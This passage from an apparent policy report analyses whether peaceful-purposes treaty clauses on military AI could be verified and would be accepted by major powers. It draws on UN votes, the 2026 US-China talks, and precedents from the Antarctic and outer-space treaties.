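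Copied weights make the problem worse, because copying a file leaves nothing missing from an inventory. Scher and Thiergart suggest using strong security to keep a model's weights inside one data center and monitoring that data center closely. This could work for a new, unreleased model, but it would be too late for one already on a military network, because inspectors could never be sure they had found every copy.

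Anyone can download an open-weight model, so an army can run one on its own computers without a supplier that could provide evidence of its use. If the army used a company's servers instead, the company would have an account and probably a record of requests. Classified networks can hide use even when there is a supplier. Anthropic, for example, could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude. An army that ran an open-weight model on 16 chips in a secure headquarters would escape nearly every check described so far.

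### Sampling jobs at a declared data center

Random sampling could help at sites that inspectors are allowed to enter. Suppose a declared data center keeps a complete record of its jobs, and 0.1% of them are military. An inspector picks 3,000 jobs at random. Each has a 99.9% chance of being civilian, so the chance that all of them are civilian is 0.999<sup>3000</sup>, or about 5%. The sample therefore has about a 95% chance of containing at least one military job. A sample of 3,000 is enough whether the data center has run a million jobs or a billion.

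The inspector still has to recognize the military jobs. Suppose a classifier catches all of them but wrongly flags 1% of the civilian ones. It will produce about 3 true alarms and 30 false ones, so only one alarm in eleven will be real. Somebody would have to investigate all 33, and most would involve innocent hospitals, companies or private users. If only 0.01% of the jobs were military, the inspector would need about 30,000 samples for the same 95% chance, and the 3 true alarms would come with 300 false ones.

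A classifier is unlikely to catch every military job. A question about how many trucks can cross a bridge in an hour could come from a freight company or an invading army. Military users could also describe a missile battery as a warehouse, or split a suspicious task into several innocent-looking ones. Checking which customer sent a job would remove many false alarms, but an army could use a civilian contractor's account.

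The calculation also depends on the records being complete. Kimpson's current probe and the traffic fingerprints could help, because both are meant to detect work that an operator has not declared. Neither helps with a data center that the inspector doesn't know exists, and jobs run there would be missing from even the largest sample. A government could pass every inspection by keeping military work out of its declared data centers and doing its targeting at an undeclared one.

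### Nothing to look for under clause A

Anyone building a classifier must first specify what it should detect. Under clause B, it could look for a military user or for work that supports an armed operation, and under clause C, for tasks such as ranking places to attack. Under clause A, on the non-aggressive reading, a classifier could not identify a breach from the task alone, because producing the same target list can comply with the clause in one war and breach it in another.

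More examples would not improve the classifier, because one job could breach the clause while an identical job complied with it. Telling them apart would require evidence about troop movements, government orders, and the events that led to the fighting. The correct answer could also change after an inspection. A target list that an army prepared as a precaution would become part of a breach on the day its troops unlawfully crossed the border.

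Inspectors could still establish facts for a court to use later, such as the date an army made a list. That might help show that an attack was planned in advance. It would not help the neighboring state much, because the attack would already have happened.

### The secrecy problem

States may refuse even a verification method that works if it reveals too much. In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismographs could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so the United States wanted seven on-site inspections a year, while the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, proposed three. The treaty they signed later that year left out underground tests, the only kind that needed on-site inspections. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) regards both numbers as political judgments about how much uncertainty each government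 could accept, because an inspection was also an opportunity to spy.

Daley applies this to AI, drawing on work by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman on why arms control is rare. Inspectors need enough access to judge whether a rival is complying, but that access can also reveal weaknesses to exploit in a war. Software that finds more violations in a set of records can also find more secrets in them, so better analysis does not solve the problem. Daley's main example is an agreement to declare large training runs, where an inspector would mostly need to know how much computing somebody had done. To check a rule about military use, an inspector would need information that is much more sensitive. An army's requests to a model could reveal which enemy units it had located, how it had found them and what it planned to do next.

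Commercial secrets can be an obstacle too. Wasil and colleagues note that the United States rejected a proposal for verifying compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention because of concerns about proprietary information. AI companies would have similar objections to showing inspectors their model weights or their customers' requests.

Baker and colleagues describe a partial solution called Confidential Computing, which some AI chips already support. Both sides first examine a test program. One side then supplies its records and the other its test questions, all encrypted. The chip runs the program and releases only a short result, such as "pass" or "fail", so neither side reads the other's material. Baker and colleagues expect that skilled attackers could defeat current versions.

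Even a secure version would be hard to use for clause C. If the classifier wrongly flagged 1% of permitted jobs, a large sample would almost always produce at least one "fail". The inspector would then ask to read the flagged request, which is what the army had hoped to avoid. The method is better suited to tests with clear answers, such as whether a file is a copy of a particular model, than to judging what a request was for.

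### What could still work

Inspectors cannot observe peaceful purposes directly, so drafters would have to replace the phrase with claims that inspectors can check. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) similarly examines how governance goals can become "concrete, checkable claims" before considering ways to verify them. "This data center has no military customers" is one such claim. The table lists five sources of evidence that could help show whether the specimen clauses are obeyed. The entries are inferences, because nobody has tried any of these methods on a peaceful-purposes clause for AI.

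| Source of evidence | Clauses it could support | Secrets it would expose |
|---|---|---|
| Declared facilities closed to military customers | D; B at that facility only | Customer lists and security arrangements |
| Procurement and contract records | B; C if the contract names the task; D if it names the laboratory's model | Suppliers, budgets and gaps in military capability |
| Audited access logs | B, C and D | Users' requests, including military plans and intelligence |
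| National intelligence | All four, though for A mainly by showing who attacked | The accusing state's sources and methods |
| Protected whistleblowers | B, C and D; A only if they reveal plans for an unlawful attack | Whatever the person knows, unless the channel limits it |

**Closed facilities.** Clause D is the easiest of the four to check, because the members own the laboratory. They could keep its models inside the listed data centers, approve every customer, and let inspectors examine the accounts without entering a military base. If everyone obeys the clause, the laboratory's records should contain no military secrets. Baker and colleagues think that chip security features and devices on the network might eventually show that a model's weights had stayed on approved chips and that all its uses were known. The members would still have to watch for front companies and for employees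 who might smuggle out a copy of the weights. For clause B, a closed facility would prove only that no military work was happening there.

**Procurement and contract records** would be most useful under clause B, because an army that pays for access to a frontier model has probably breached the clause or is about to. Under clause C, a contract for "all lawful uses" would not show whether the army was ranking targets. A contract to connect a model to a targeting system would be better evidence. An army can get open-weight models without a purchase contract, but it may still pay a company to install them or supply the chips. Governments could also hide the important terms in secret annexes.

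**Audited access logs.** A log of requests and answers is the best evidence of whether clause C is obeyed, since it can show that a model recommended a target. *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief from the United Nations' scientific advisory board, recommends audit trails that are difficult to falsify and warns that self-reporting does not replace outside oversight. Fujimoto and Benz say that, for military AI, states would need to agree on which weights, code, training data and logs to share with inspectors. An army might let its own government's auditors read the logs and give the treaty body only a summary, but its rivals would then have to trust those auditors. Outside inspectors might get fuller access at a civilian data center, but they would learn less about the army.

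**National intelligence.** A state can study satellite images, intercept messages and recruit sources without its rival's cooperation. Baker and colleagues consider this feasible but hard for third parties to verify. Intelligence is also the only source of evidence in the table that could help much in checking clause A, because it might show that an army was preparing an unlawful attack. But that evidence would be about the war, and the clause on AI would add little to it. Under the other clauses, a government that knew its rival was using a model for targeting might keep quiet to protect its source. Smaller states with weak intelligence services would depend on what their allies chose to tell them.

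**Protected whistleblowers.** Insiders can expose a secret program, as Soviet defectors did under the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no formal inspections. Outsiders with good sources can too. Wasil and colleagues recount that an Iranian opposition group revealed Iran's secret nuclear work in 2002, and that IAEA inspectors then found violations. Baker and colleagues propose channels through which staff could report privately on a narrow set of questions. They doubt that such channels would work reliably for small deployments, because running a model on a handful of chips takes few people. But many people would know about a model that a whole army uses for targeting. The Maven system, for example, has more than 100,000 users.

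The wording of the clause affects how useful those witnesses would be. Under clause C, a soldier who knew nothing about how the war began could still report that a model was ranking buildings for attack. Under clause A, the same soldier would have to decide whether the war was lawful. Telling a foreign inspector about a classified system is a crime in most countries, so the agreement would have to require each party to make an exception in its secrecy laws. The governments most likely to cheat would be the least likely to honor that exception.

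## Finding out what military powers would accept

Nobody has asked a government to sign any of the four specimen clauses, so each government's likely answer must be inferred from its votes, its officials' statements, and the declarations it has joined. Governments often discuss human control of weapons, which bears on clause C, but they hardly ever discuss giving up all military use of AI, as clause B would require.

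### Votes at the United Nations

The UN General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, approved two resolutions on military AI on 6 November 2025. The United States and Russia opposed both (Klare, 2025, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*). The first resolution encouraged states to address the opportunities and risks of military AI and set up a three-day exchange of views. It passed by 166 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions. The second, on AI in nuclear command, called on nuclear-armed states to make sure that humans have ultimate control over the use of nuclear weapons. It passed by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions.

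Neither resolution would have restricted any army, and the United States had voted for a similar text on military AI in 2024. Its delegation explained the change by warning of a global regime with "centralized control over a critical technology," which is an objection to where the talks might lead. This is good evidence that the current administration would reject a treaty run by a UN agency, but weaker evidence that it would reject a limit it negotiated directly with Beijing.

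The full Assembly adopted the resolution on military AI in December 2025, by 167 to 5. According to Bruun and colleagues, the United States, Russia, Burundi, Israel and North Korea opposed it. France and Britain were among its sponsors, and China neither opposed it nor abstained. China did abstain on a separate resolution about autonomous weapons, which, once activated, can find, select and attack targets without human intervention. That resolution passed by 164 to 6, with the United States and Russia again opposed. The next year's vote was almost the same, judging by Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

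These majorities are weak evidence of what the supporters would accept in a treaty, because a General Assembly resolution does not bind them. The views that 31 governments sent to the UN secretary-general for a 2025 report on military AI are more useful. According to a summary by Bruun and colleagues, many of these governments wanted rules based on how armies use AI, not on the technology itself. That favors clause C over a clause that names particular models. But the 31 governments make up less than a sixth of the UN's members.

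### Three meetings in 2026

On 4 and 5 February 2026, 85 countries met in A Coruña, Spain, for the third summit on the responsible military use of AI. Only 35 signed the closing declaration, and neither the United States nor China did, according to Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*.

China's delegate, Li Chijiang, said that weapon systems should always remain under human control and that states should give up their "obsession with absolute military advantage." He also said that China would "advance military intelligentization," its term for building AI into its armed forces. A government with that plan cannot sign clause B. Li promised to support military uses of AI that "serve the maintenance of peace and security," so a Chinese lawyer might read clause A as allowing some military uses because they are peaceful.

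The exchange of views that the General Assembly had ordered took place in Geneva from 15 to 17 June. The United States did not attend. Klare (2026), in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*, reports that participants considered information exchanges, a voluntary pledge to keep AI out of decisions to kill people, and a legally binding ban on AI in targeting systems, which would resemble item (a) of clause C. They reached no consensus, and most agreed only that they should keep talking. Russia's representative firmly opposed any binding measure.

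Governments took a more concrete step in November, at a review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty that contains the ban on blinding lasers. On 20 November, EconoTimes' *U.N. Weapons Talks Close With Lethal-AI Mandate Still Unclear* (2026) reported that the mandate for further talks was unresolved and that governments were divided between binding rules and a less formal process. The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026) reports that they settled the mandate the next day, agreeing to start developing rules for autonomous weapons after 13 years of discussion. Experts have two years to draft a text, but governments left open whether it will be legally binding. The same article reports that the United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement and that Russia had also resisted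 binding rules.

Decisions under this convention need consensus, so either country could have blocked the work but chose not to, and either can still block the result. The rules would also cover only part of clause C, because they would apply to autonomous weapons, such as a drone that picks its own target, and not to a model that ranks 200 sites for an officer to approve. Bruun and colleagues recount that in earlier talks, China, Israel, Russia and the United States insisted on keeping the word "lethal" in the description of the weapons being discussed. Most other states wanted to delete it, because the word might exclude weapons that injure people or destroy property without killing anyone.

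### What Trump and Xi agreed

President Trump and President Xi Jinping discussed AI at two meetings in the fall of 2026, the first during Xi's state visit to Washington in September. A White House fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), announced a regular dialogue on "super intelligence," Trump's preferred name for AI, and a channel for communicating about incidents. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, points out that the fact sheet does not define an incident. The two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

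The Chinese account of the visit was similar but had a different emphasis. Foreign Minister Wang Yi said the leaders had agreed to make good use of their AI dialogue and jointly prevent the misuse of AI, according to The New Indian Express' *Xi-Trump summit advances strategic stability in China-US ties* (2026). Wang also said that, for China, fairness between the two countries included "not seeking unilateral absolute advantage," as Xinhua's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026) reports. Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, stressed the limits of the talks, writing that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance."

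The second meeting took place in Shenzhen on 19 November, and the two accounts of it differ more. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who had traveled with Trump, described a military agreement on television the next day. He said that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions." He then said that both sides agreed "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved."

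Bessent's versions of the rule would prohibit different things. A drone that chose and struck a single truck on its own would break a rule covering every military decision, but perhaps not one covering only major operations. A rule covering only the launch of an operation might let AI choose targets once the operation had begun.

The Chinese account does not mention a military agreement. In China Military's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says that the two countries should coordinate against AI's safety risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control." This covers both civilian and military AI, but the account does not say the two leaders agreed to it. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) notes that China's foreign ministry described no specific safety mechanism.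 Trump said only that he and Xi agreed it was good to have guardrails for AI, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

Bessent's account is still plausible, because Li had told the summit in Spain much the same about weapons. But neither government appears to have published a text of the understanding, and neither has explained how it will work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026). Trump, Xi and President Putin of Russia did release a joint declaration in Shenzhen that day. Its four points, published in Xinhua's *Full text* (2026), include a promise of talks on nuclear risks but don't mention AI, and Putin said nobody would be forced to comply.

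The two countries left a better record in November 2024, when Xi and President Biden affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included the point in their accounts of the meeting. A future American president who accused China of breaking the Shenzhen understanding could cite only a television interview.

The pledge would let both armies use AI in war and regulate only how they do it, so even a signed version would not be a peaceful-purposes clause. An army, even the aggressor, could have a model rank 200 sites for bombing and still comply if an officer approved the list. Clause C forbids that ranking whether or not a human approves it. The Pentagon already says it does not want autonomous weapons without human involvement, so it would give up little at present by accepting the pledge. It may have to give up more if wars speed up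 so much that an officer has no time to decide.

### China's claim to peaceful use

China uses the language of peaceful purposes at the United Nations more than any other large power, but mostly to claim access to technology. In 2021 it introduced a resolution, *Promoting international cooperation on peaceful uses in the context of international security* (2021), which the UN General Assembly adopted by 78 votes to 53, with 32 abstentions. Its 27 sponsors in the First Committee included Russia and Pakistan, according to the Chinese foreign ministry's *The 76th UNGA First Committee Adopted Resolution Promoting International Cooperation* (2021).

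China has brought the resolution back three times since. In October 2026, the First Committee approved a version that calls on states to protect developing countries' right to use technology peacefully. It also asks them to avoid restrictions that conflict with their international obligations, according to Yicai's *外交部：中方提交和平利用科技决议得到国际社会广泛支持* (2026). After the full Assembly adopted it, a foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, linked it to the rapid development of AI. Yicai's *中国提交的决议再获高票通过* (2026) reports that he said states which abuse export controls to build a technological "iron curtain" have little support. The evident target is the United States, which tightened its limits on China's access to advanced AI chips in the same month as the Shenzhen meeting, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries.

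The argument has a precedent in the NPT, which the UN General Assembly's *Promoting international cooperation on peaceful uses in the context of international security* (2022) cites. The treaty forbids most of its parties to make nuclear weapons but recognizes their "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy. Developing countries accepted the ban partly in return for that right, and they could reasonably ask for a similar bargain on AI.

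In 2021, 53 states opposed the resolution. The same number opposed one paragraph of the 2024 version when the First Committee voted on it separately, according to a report to the UN General Assembly. These states probably object that a right to peaceful use would weaken controls on dual-use goods, since a supplier cannot tell from an order of chips whether they will run a hospital's records or a military headquarters' planning software. China acted on the same concern when it restricted dual-use exports to Japan in 2026.

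In 2026, Russia drafted a United Nations resolution that says AI should not be the privilege of a few countries or companies and calls for wider access for developing countries. The resolution expressly excludes military uses, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *尽管西方反对，俄罗斯仍在联合国推动通过一项人工智能决议* (2026). The General Assembly's economic committee approved it in November by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions (EconoTimes, *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote*, 2026), over objections from the United States and the European Union. So Russia wants the United Nations to widen access to civilian AI but opposes binding rules on military AI.

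Given this diplomacy, China could sign clause A and then argue that chips for civilian use are peaceful, so other parties have no grounds to withhold them. The United States might refuse the clause for that reason alone. Drafters should therefore state whether the clause gives anyone a right to supplies. If it gives no such right, China would lose one of its main reasons to sign.

### One-sided compliance, the value of a lead and shared danger

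Jin Liang, a Beijing Daily reporter quoted by Geopolitechs, is unusually direct about why the United States and China stayed out of the declaration in Spain. He says military AI is secret, so each side fears that the other would sign and cheat. He calls this a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides would gain from restraint but each does better by breaking it. Jin writes about American motives as a reporter for a rival country's official newspaper, and he does not speak for the Chinese government, but his reasoning does not depend on who presents it.

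Suppose two rival armies are deciding whether to let AI rank targets. In this invented example, each scores 3 if both refrain and 1 if both use it. If only one uses it, that army scores 5 and the other scores 0. If *p* is the chance that the rival refrains, refraining is worth 3*p* on average, while using AI is worth 5*p* + (1 − *p*), or 4*p* + 1, which is always larger. Each army would use AI even if it were certain that its rival would not, so better inspections alone would not persuade it to refrain.

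Now suppose an army is deciding whether to let AI advise on launching nuclear weapons, and bad advice could start a war that destroyed both countries. Being the only side to use AI is then worth less, say 2 instead of 5. Using AI is now worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or *p* + 1, and refraining is still worth 3*p*, so refraining is better whenever *p* is above one half. The army would accept a limit if it had fairly good reason to think its rival would too, and inspections or a public promise could supply that reason.

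These examples leave out retaliation. If a rival would soon discover the cheating and start using AI too, the army that cheated might keep its score of 5 only briefly, which could make a limit on targeting acceptable as well. But cheating would be hard to discover, because the evidence of how an army uses a model is on its secret networks. The fear of undetected cheating is probably greater in Washington, since American contracts, court cases and newspapers would reveal more about an American breach than Chinese publications would about a Chinese one.

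The value of a lead also affects what each side wants to limit. Bessent argued that American companies must stay ahead because that is the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. Jin thinks the United States wants to preserve a first-mover's advantage in military AI, while China is catching up quickly and doesn't want rules that would keep it behind. A limit on training new models would tend to keep the leader ahead, so it should appeal more to the leader. A limit on use, such as clause C, bars both armies from using AI for the same tasks. The leader gives up more, and the follower may find it easier to accept.

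The best case for agreement is that some military uses endanger the side that adopts them. Participants in the Geneva exchange warned that faster decisions leave less time for human judgment and could escalate a conflict by accident. Bessent said that keeping a human involved had "nothing to do with competition." He is right about the decision to launch nuclear weapons, where neither side gains from a machine's mistake, but less convincing about ordinary targeting, where the side that keeps humans in every decision may be slower than an enemy that does not.

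### Which clauses each power could sign

The table gives the likely answer of five major military powers under their present policies. Every entry is an inference.

| State | Clause A | Clause B | Clause C | Clause D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Possible on the non-aggressive reading, if no UN body enforces it | No | Not as written; perhaps a narrower rule on nuclear decisions | Unlikely with China; possible with allies |
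| China | Likely, especially if it supports a claim to technology | No | Not as written; perhaps a narrower rule on nuclear decisions | Likely if membership brings access to technology |
| Russia | Likely if it is not binding | No | No | Possible if membership brings access to technology |
| France and Britain | Likely | No | Perhaps parts of it, if their rivals also sign | Likely |

Clause A would attract the most signatures because it requires the least. None of these five would sign Clause B, since all of them are putting AI into their armed forces. Even the governments that most want rules on military AI have asked to limit how armies use it, not to end its use.

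Military powers would differ most over Clause C. Item (a), on choosing targets, would deprive American forces of one of the Maven system's main functions. Russia would find item (b) hard to accept because it uses drones that reportedly pick their own targets, and it rejects binding measures in any case. In 2025, France and 41 other countries, not including Britain, told the autonomous-weapons talks in a joint statement that they were ready to negotiate a new instrument. This suggests that France has some interest in item (b), but the statement left open whether the instrument should be binding.

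Item (c), on nuclear weapons, has the best prospects, but only in a weaker form. As written, it forbids a model even to advise on their use. In 2024, American and Chinese leaders affirmed that a human must make the decision to use them. A rule requiring that would still let a model analyze warnings of an attack and suggest a response. The American vote against the nuclear resolution in 2025 doesn't rule out this weaker version, since the administration said its worry was global governance, and Bessent later endorsed human involvement in broader terms.

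American policy could also change within the life of a treaty. The United States launched a declaration on responsible military AI in 2023, voted for UN talks in 2024 and voted against them in 2025, after a new president took office. A treaty that needs the votes of two-thirds of the Senate would have to appeal to both parties.

Whether military powers would accept Clause D depends on who shares the laboratory. China has asked for wider access to technology for years, and a joint laboratory would provide some. The United States would probably refuse to build one with China, because it would give Chinese researchers access to computing power that American export rules now deny them. A laboratory that worked only on AI safety would be easier to agree on, since both leaders spoke in Shenzhen of cooperating on AI's dangers. But it would produce little that armies want, so its members would give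 up very little by promising not to use its work for military purposes.

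## Judging whether a clause would constrain or mainly legitimize defense use

A government could sign clause A without changing what it does. The clause might even help its defense ministry, which could then call its work peaceful under an international treaty. The number of signatories is therefore weak evidence of whether a clause restricts anybody.

A better test of constraint is whether the clause makes a party give up something it would otherwise have done, change how it does it, or justify doing it. Lamberth and Scharre use a similar standard, counting arms control as successful to the extent that it limits how states develop, make or use a weapon. Perfect compliance isn't enough to meet this test, because a state that never wanted a military base in Antarctica obeys the ban on them without giving anything up. Japan's old reading of "peaceful" met the test because it kept the country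 from building sharper satellite cameras.

Having to justify a use is the weakest of the three effects. It constrains an army only if someone might reject the justification. If the army's lawyers approve every request, the clause only adds paperwork.

Nobody can observe what a government would have done without the clause, so the evidence has to be indirect. Researchers can compare a government's conduct before and after it joins the treaty, or compare its conduct where the clause applies with its conduct elsewhere. For clause C, a defense ministry canceling a contract for target-ranking software after ratifying the treaty would be a sign of constraint. An army that moved the ranking from a frontier model to older software would also have changed its conduct, even if its neighbors were no safer.

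Such evidence is easy to misread, since a ministry may also cancel software because it works badly. The best evidence would be a document in which officials who wanted to go ahead with a project wrote that the treaty prevented them. Governments keep most such documents secret, but budget papers, court cases and answers to legislators sometimes reveal them.

### How a clause could legitimize defense work

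According to the legitimation argument, if a treaty forbids some military uses in vague terms, governments treat everything it doesn't clearly forbid as allowed. This changes little in law, because states may generally do what no rule prohibits, even without a treaty. It matters more in politics, where a government can tell its critics that the world has already agreed on the rules. Phan makes part of this case about space, arguing that the lack of a definition of "peaceful purposes" lets rivals escalate toward hostile and aggressive conduct.

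Defense work then gains the label "peaceful". The 1958 US law that created NASA declared that space activities should be devoted to peaceful purposes, and the same section made the Defense Department responsible for weapons and military operations in space. Under clause A, a government could likewise describe a model that ranks targets for self-defense as a peaceful use of AI. A company facing a staff protest like the one that led Google to leave Project Maven could tell its employees that the work counts as peaceful under an international treaty.

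Finally, the parties may claim technology in return for their promise. Article IV of the NPT contains the right to peaceful nuclear energy and obliges the parties to facilitate "the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and scientific and technological information". Iran has long cited this article to defend enriching uranium, which can fuel a power station or, at higher enrichment, a bomb. Roberts favors a similar bargain for AI but concedes that India's and Pakistan's early weapons programs used technology from Atoms for Peace, the American program to share civilian nuclear technology.

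A party that got all of this would have gained a respectable label and a claim on other countries' chips without giving up anything.

No scholar discussed here makes the full argument that a peaceful-purposes clause for AI would mainly legitimize defense use. Persoz comes closest, but she writes about space law, where she thinks later practice has emptied the peaceful-purposes principle of its substance. Lamberth and Scharre warn that talks on military AI could become "ethics-washing", in which well-meaning statements make improper uses look legitimate. They still want the talks, as long as governments act on their own statements.

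The argument that a peaceful-purposes clause would mainly legitimize defense use is weakest on cause and effect. Armies adopted frontier AI without a treaty calling it peaceful, so the label matters only if it brings them additional benefits, such as money, willing suppliers or less public opposition. The European Space Agency's peaceful-purposes article didn't stop member states from funding defense work, but that doesn't show that it encouraged them to.

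### How even a vague clause could help

Defenders of a clause reply that it would make a defense ministry justify uses of AI it otherwise wouldn't have to explain. If the ministry wanted a model to choose targets, a rival, a journalist or a member of parliament could ask how that use is peaceful, and the ministry would have to find an answer.

In January 2026 the US State Department announced a surprise inspection of Australian, Chinese, Indian and Russian stations in Antarctica, saying it aimed to ensure that the continent "remains reserved for peaceful purposes only". *The United States Staying the Course in Antarctica* (Muntean, 2026), by the department's former senior adviser on Antarctica, credits the Antarctic Treaty with "significant oversight and deterrence benefits" for countries that use its inspection rules. The administration that ordered the inspection has voted against UN talks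 on military AI, yet it found the peaceful-purposes phrase useful for judging its rivals.

A clause can also give people inside a country grounds to refuse. A government lawyer can decline to approve a contract, a legislator can withhold money, and a company can turn down work that the law forbids. Such a law would have put Anthropic in a stronger position than its own contract terms did. Lamberth and Scharre cite political scientist James Morrow's study of 48 wars between states from 1900 to 1991. By their account, domestic institutions in democracies make treaties somewhat "sticky", so a democracy is more likely to keep complying after its opponent has stopped. But Morrow also found that violations by one side almost always led to violations by the other, and that "unilateral restraint is rare". An American critic could object that this stickiness would restrain Washington more than Beijing.

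The last part of the reply is that governments can tighten a weak clause later. Roberts admits that Atoms for Peace did not prevent the spread of weapons technology, but credits it with preparing the way for the IAEA and the NPT. Nuclear inspections were weak at first and gradually became established. Herman Phleger, who led the American negotiators of the Antarctic Treaty, told senators that its inspections would be "a valuable source of practical experience" for later arms control with the Soviet Union.

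The historical evidence for this hope is mixed. Suppliers tightened the nuclear pledge after India's 1974 explosion, when they could still withhold fuel and equipment, but Japan and the European Space Agency loosened their readings of "peaceful purposes" when they felt threatened. A vague phrase is easy to tighten or loosen, and governments that are arming themselves have more reason to loosen it.

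The reply also depends heavily on the wording. Under the non-aggressive reading of clause A, a lawyer who asked about a target list would hear that it was for self-defense, and the discussion would probably end there. If a company refused to help make the list, its government could quote the clause against it, since the treaty would count the work as peaceful. Under clause C, the lawyer and the company could cite a written ban.

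### What inspectors have found in Antarctica

Antarctica is the best evidence that a peaceful-purposes clause can hold. Inspectors have reported no military bases or weapons tests there since the treaty took effect in 1961. Before that, armed forces were active on the continent. The US Navy sent about 4,700 people and 13 ships in the summer of 1946–47 to train and test equipment in polar conditions, and in 1952 Argentine sailors fired over the heads of a British party landing at Hope Bay.

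Governments carried out 60 inspections in Antarctica between 1961 and February 2020, according to *Antarctic Monitoring Tools in Action*, Muntean's study for CSIS, a Washington research institute. New Zealand made the first in 1963, at two American stations, and the United States inspected Soviet stations the next year. Inspectors don't have to announce their visits, though they usually give short notice as a courtesy. In 2020, Muntean led an American team that notified three stations about 36 hours before it reached the first. The team found no weapons, military equipment or explosives. Italy and South Korea had military personnel at their stations, but the Antarctic Treaty permits this for peaceful work.

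Australian inspectors visited six sites that same season, including Chinese and Russian ones. The Australian Antarctic Division's *Australian Antarctic Treaty Inspections 2020* reports that they had full access and that everything they observed complied with the treaty, including its rule against militarization. Australia inspected French and Italian sites in December 2023. The American inspection in January 2026 lasted five days and its team included the Defense Department, according to the Modern War Institute, a research center at West Point. The treaty parties welcomed the resulting report at their meeting in Hiroshima that May, according to the *Host Country Communiqué* (2026) from Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

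Sixty inspections in almost as many years is about one a year for a whole continent. The Australians' inspection of Molodezhnaya, a Russian station, was the first on the ground there since 1983. The Antarctic Treaty Consultative Meeting's *Report of the Intersessional Contact Group on Inspections in Antarctica* (2017) discusses stations that nobody had inspected since the treaty's environmental protocol took effect in 1998, and mentions cost and a lack of ships and aircraft as obstacles.

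The duty to give advance notice works even less well. CSIS found that only 10 of the 29 countries with a vote at treaty meetings had filed their annual report in each of the previous ten years. China filed none from 2017 to 2022. The treaty requires parties to report the military personnel and equipment they plan to send, but hardly any do. The Hiroshima meeting asked governments to redouble their efforts.

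Inspectors also cannot easily judge equipment with both civilian and military applications. The Soufan Center (2026), a security research group, cites a report that four Chinese stations can serve as reference points for BeiDou, China's counterpart to GPS. It also cites CSIS's view that a fifth, Qinling, may be positioned to collect signals intelligence from Australia and New Zealand. OSW's *Krill, space and the race for the seventh continent* (2026) describes China's research facilities as important to its rivalry with the United States in space. A Chinese embassy spokesperson replied that China's activities are consistent with the treaty system. CSIS wants inspectors to examine American, Russian and European satellite equipment more closely too.

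Collecting data through antennas is the Antarctic activity most like military AI, because its purpose depends on how people use the information. An inspector can photograph an antenna but can't tell from the photograph who will use its data. The Antarctic Treaty's peaceful-purposes clause has also settled less about this activity than about any other in Antarctica.

### How military satellites became accepted

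Military satellites became routine within a few years. When the United States began photographing the Soviet Union from orbit in 1960, the Soviet government called it espionage. In June 1962 it proposed a UN declaration that would have condemned the use of satellites to collect intelligence on foreign territory. But it had put its own working spy satellite into orbit that April, and it dropped the demand in the fall of 1963. Neither the declaration on space that the General Assembly adopted in December 1963 nor the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 mentioned spy satellites.

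The two governments later gave these satellites legal protection. In the 1972 treaty limiting missile defenses, each promised not to interfere with the other's "national technical means of verification", a phrase that covered spy satellites. Wasil and colleagues note that the later START treaties on nuclear weapons also relied mainly on satellites for verification and included a similar promise. Soviet diplomats had wanted to ban satellite spying, but it became a way to check compliance with arms control. Legitimizing a military use can therefore make countries safer, a possibility often missing from the legitimation argument.

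Satellites have since been used for more warlike purposes, such as guiding bombs, and the United States now says it has weapons in orbit. The specific ban has worked better, as no state is known to have stationed a nuclear weapon in orbit. From 1969 the Soviet Union did deploy a missile that could carry a warhead part of the way around the Earth, but the ban did not cover it because the warhead would not have completed an orbit.

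The treaty's peaceful-purposes clause doesn't cover orbit, so the orbital record isn't evidence of a binding clause failing. It shows what happens when governments praise peaceful purposes but leave the term out of their binding rules. American officials called their satellites peaceful, which fits the legitimation argument. But the Soviet Union probably stopped objecting because it had satellites too, so the label seems to have been used to defend a practice that was spreading anyway.

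### Why the ban held in Antarctica

There are three competing explanations for why military use was constrained more in Antarctica than in orbit: the Antarctic Treaty named what it banned, it let other countries inspect, and it covered a place of little military value. The table compares four activities, and its judgments of military value are rough.

| Activity | Did the treaty ban it by name? | Could rivals inspect? | Military value at signing | Result |
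|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bases and weapons tests in Antarctica | Yes | Yes | Low | None reported |
| Satellite ground stations in Antarctica | No | The equipment, but not the use of its data | Low, but higher now | Rivals suspect military use |
| Nuclear weapons in orbit | Yes | No | Low, because ground-based missiles were easier to control | None known |
| Spy satellites | No | No | High | Routine |

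Open inspection explains the least. The ban on nuclear weapons in orbit has held without any right to inspect satellites, and inspection has not settled the suspicions about ground stations. Inspection may matter more as reassurance, because a government that can visit a rival's station whenever it likes has less reason to build its own base as a precaution.

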